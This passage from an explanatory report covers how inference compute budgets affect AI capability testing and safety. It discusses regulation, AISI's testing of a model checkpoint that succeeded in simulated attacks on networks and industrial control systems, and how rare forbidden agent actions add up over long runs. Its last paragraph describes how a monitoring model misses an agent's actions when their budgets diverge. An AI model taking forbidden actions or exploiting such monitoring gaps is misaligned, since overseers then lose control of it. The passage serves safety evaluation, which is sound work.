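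In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now requires developers to consider inference compute when assessing the most advanced models. According to Ord, the AI Act would also let regulators designate a model as risky based on its measured capabilities, whereas SB 53 would not. Those capabilities still have to be measured at some budget. This report's working definition suggests reporting reach at several budgets. AISI is trying to establish a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether reach has stopped growing. It says some organizations report their token, time and cost limits, but the practice is not yet consistent.

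Test results can also go out of date without the release of a new model. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview, it received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. This was the version that completed both simulated attacks, succeeding against a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and against an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

Safeguards have the same problem as tests. In the 2018 essay *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, distinguished three properties that a plan for safe AI might have. A plan is robust to scaling up if it still works when the system becomes much more capable than expected. It is robust to scaling down if it still works when the system is less capable than expected, and robust to relative scale if it still works when some parts of the system become much more capable than others.

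Changes in inference budgets can break all three. A larger budget gives rare failures more chances to occur. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, independently of its other steps. The chance of at least one violation is 14% over 150 steps and 78% over 1,500. The agent behaves the same way at each step in both cases, but a developer who tested only short runs would call it fairly safe.

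When one model monitors another, their relative compute budgets matter. If the agent's budget grows a hundredfold and the monitor's stays fixed, the monitor has to skip most of the record or judge it from summaries, and the agent gets many more chances to do something the monitor misses. The monitor may also fail if its own compute is reduced, for example if it works well in tests with long reasoning but is run at low effort in daily use because that is cheaper. A safety test that varies only the agent's budget will miss both failures, so testers need to vary the monitor's budget too.
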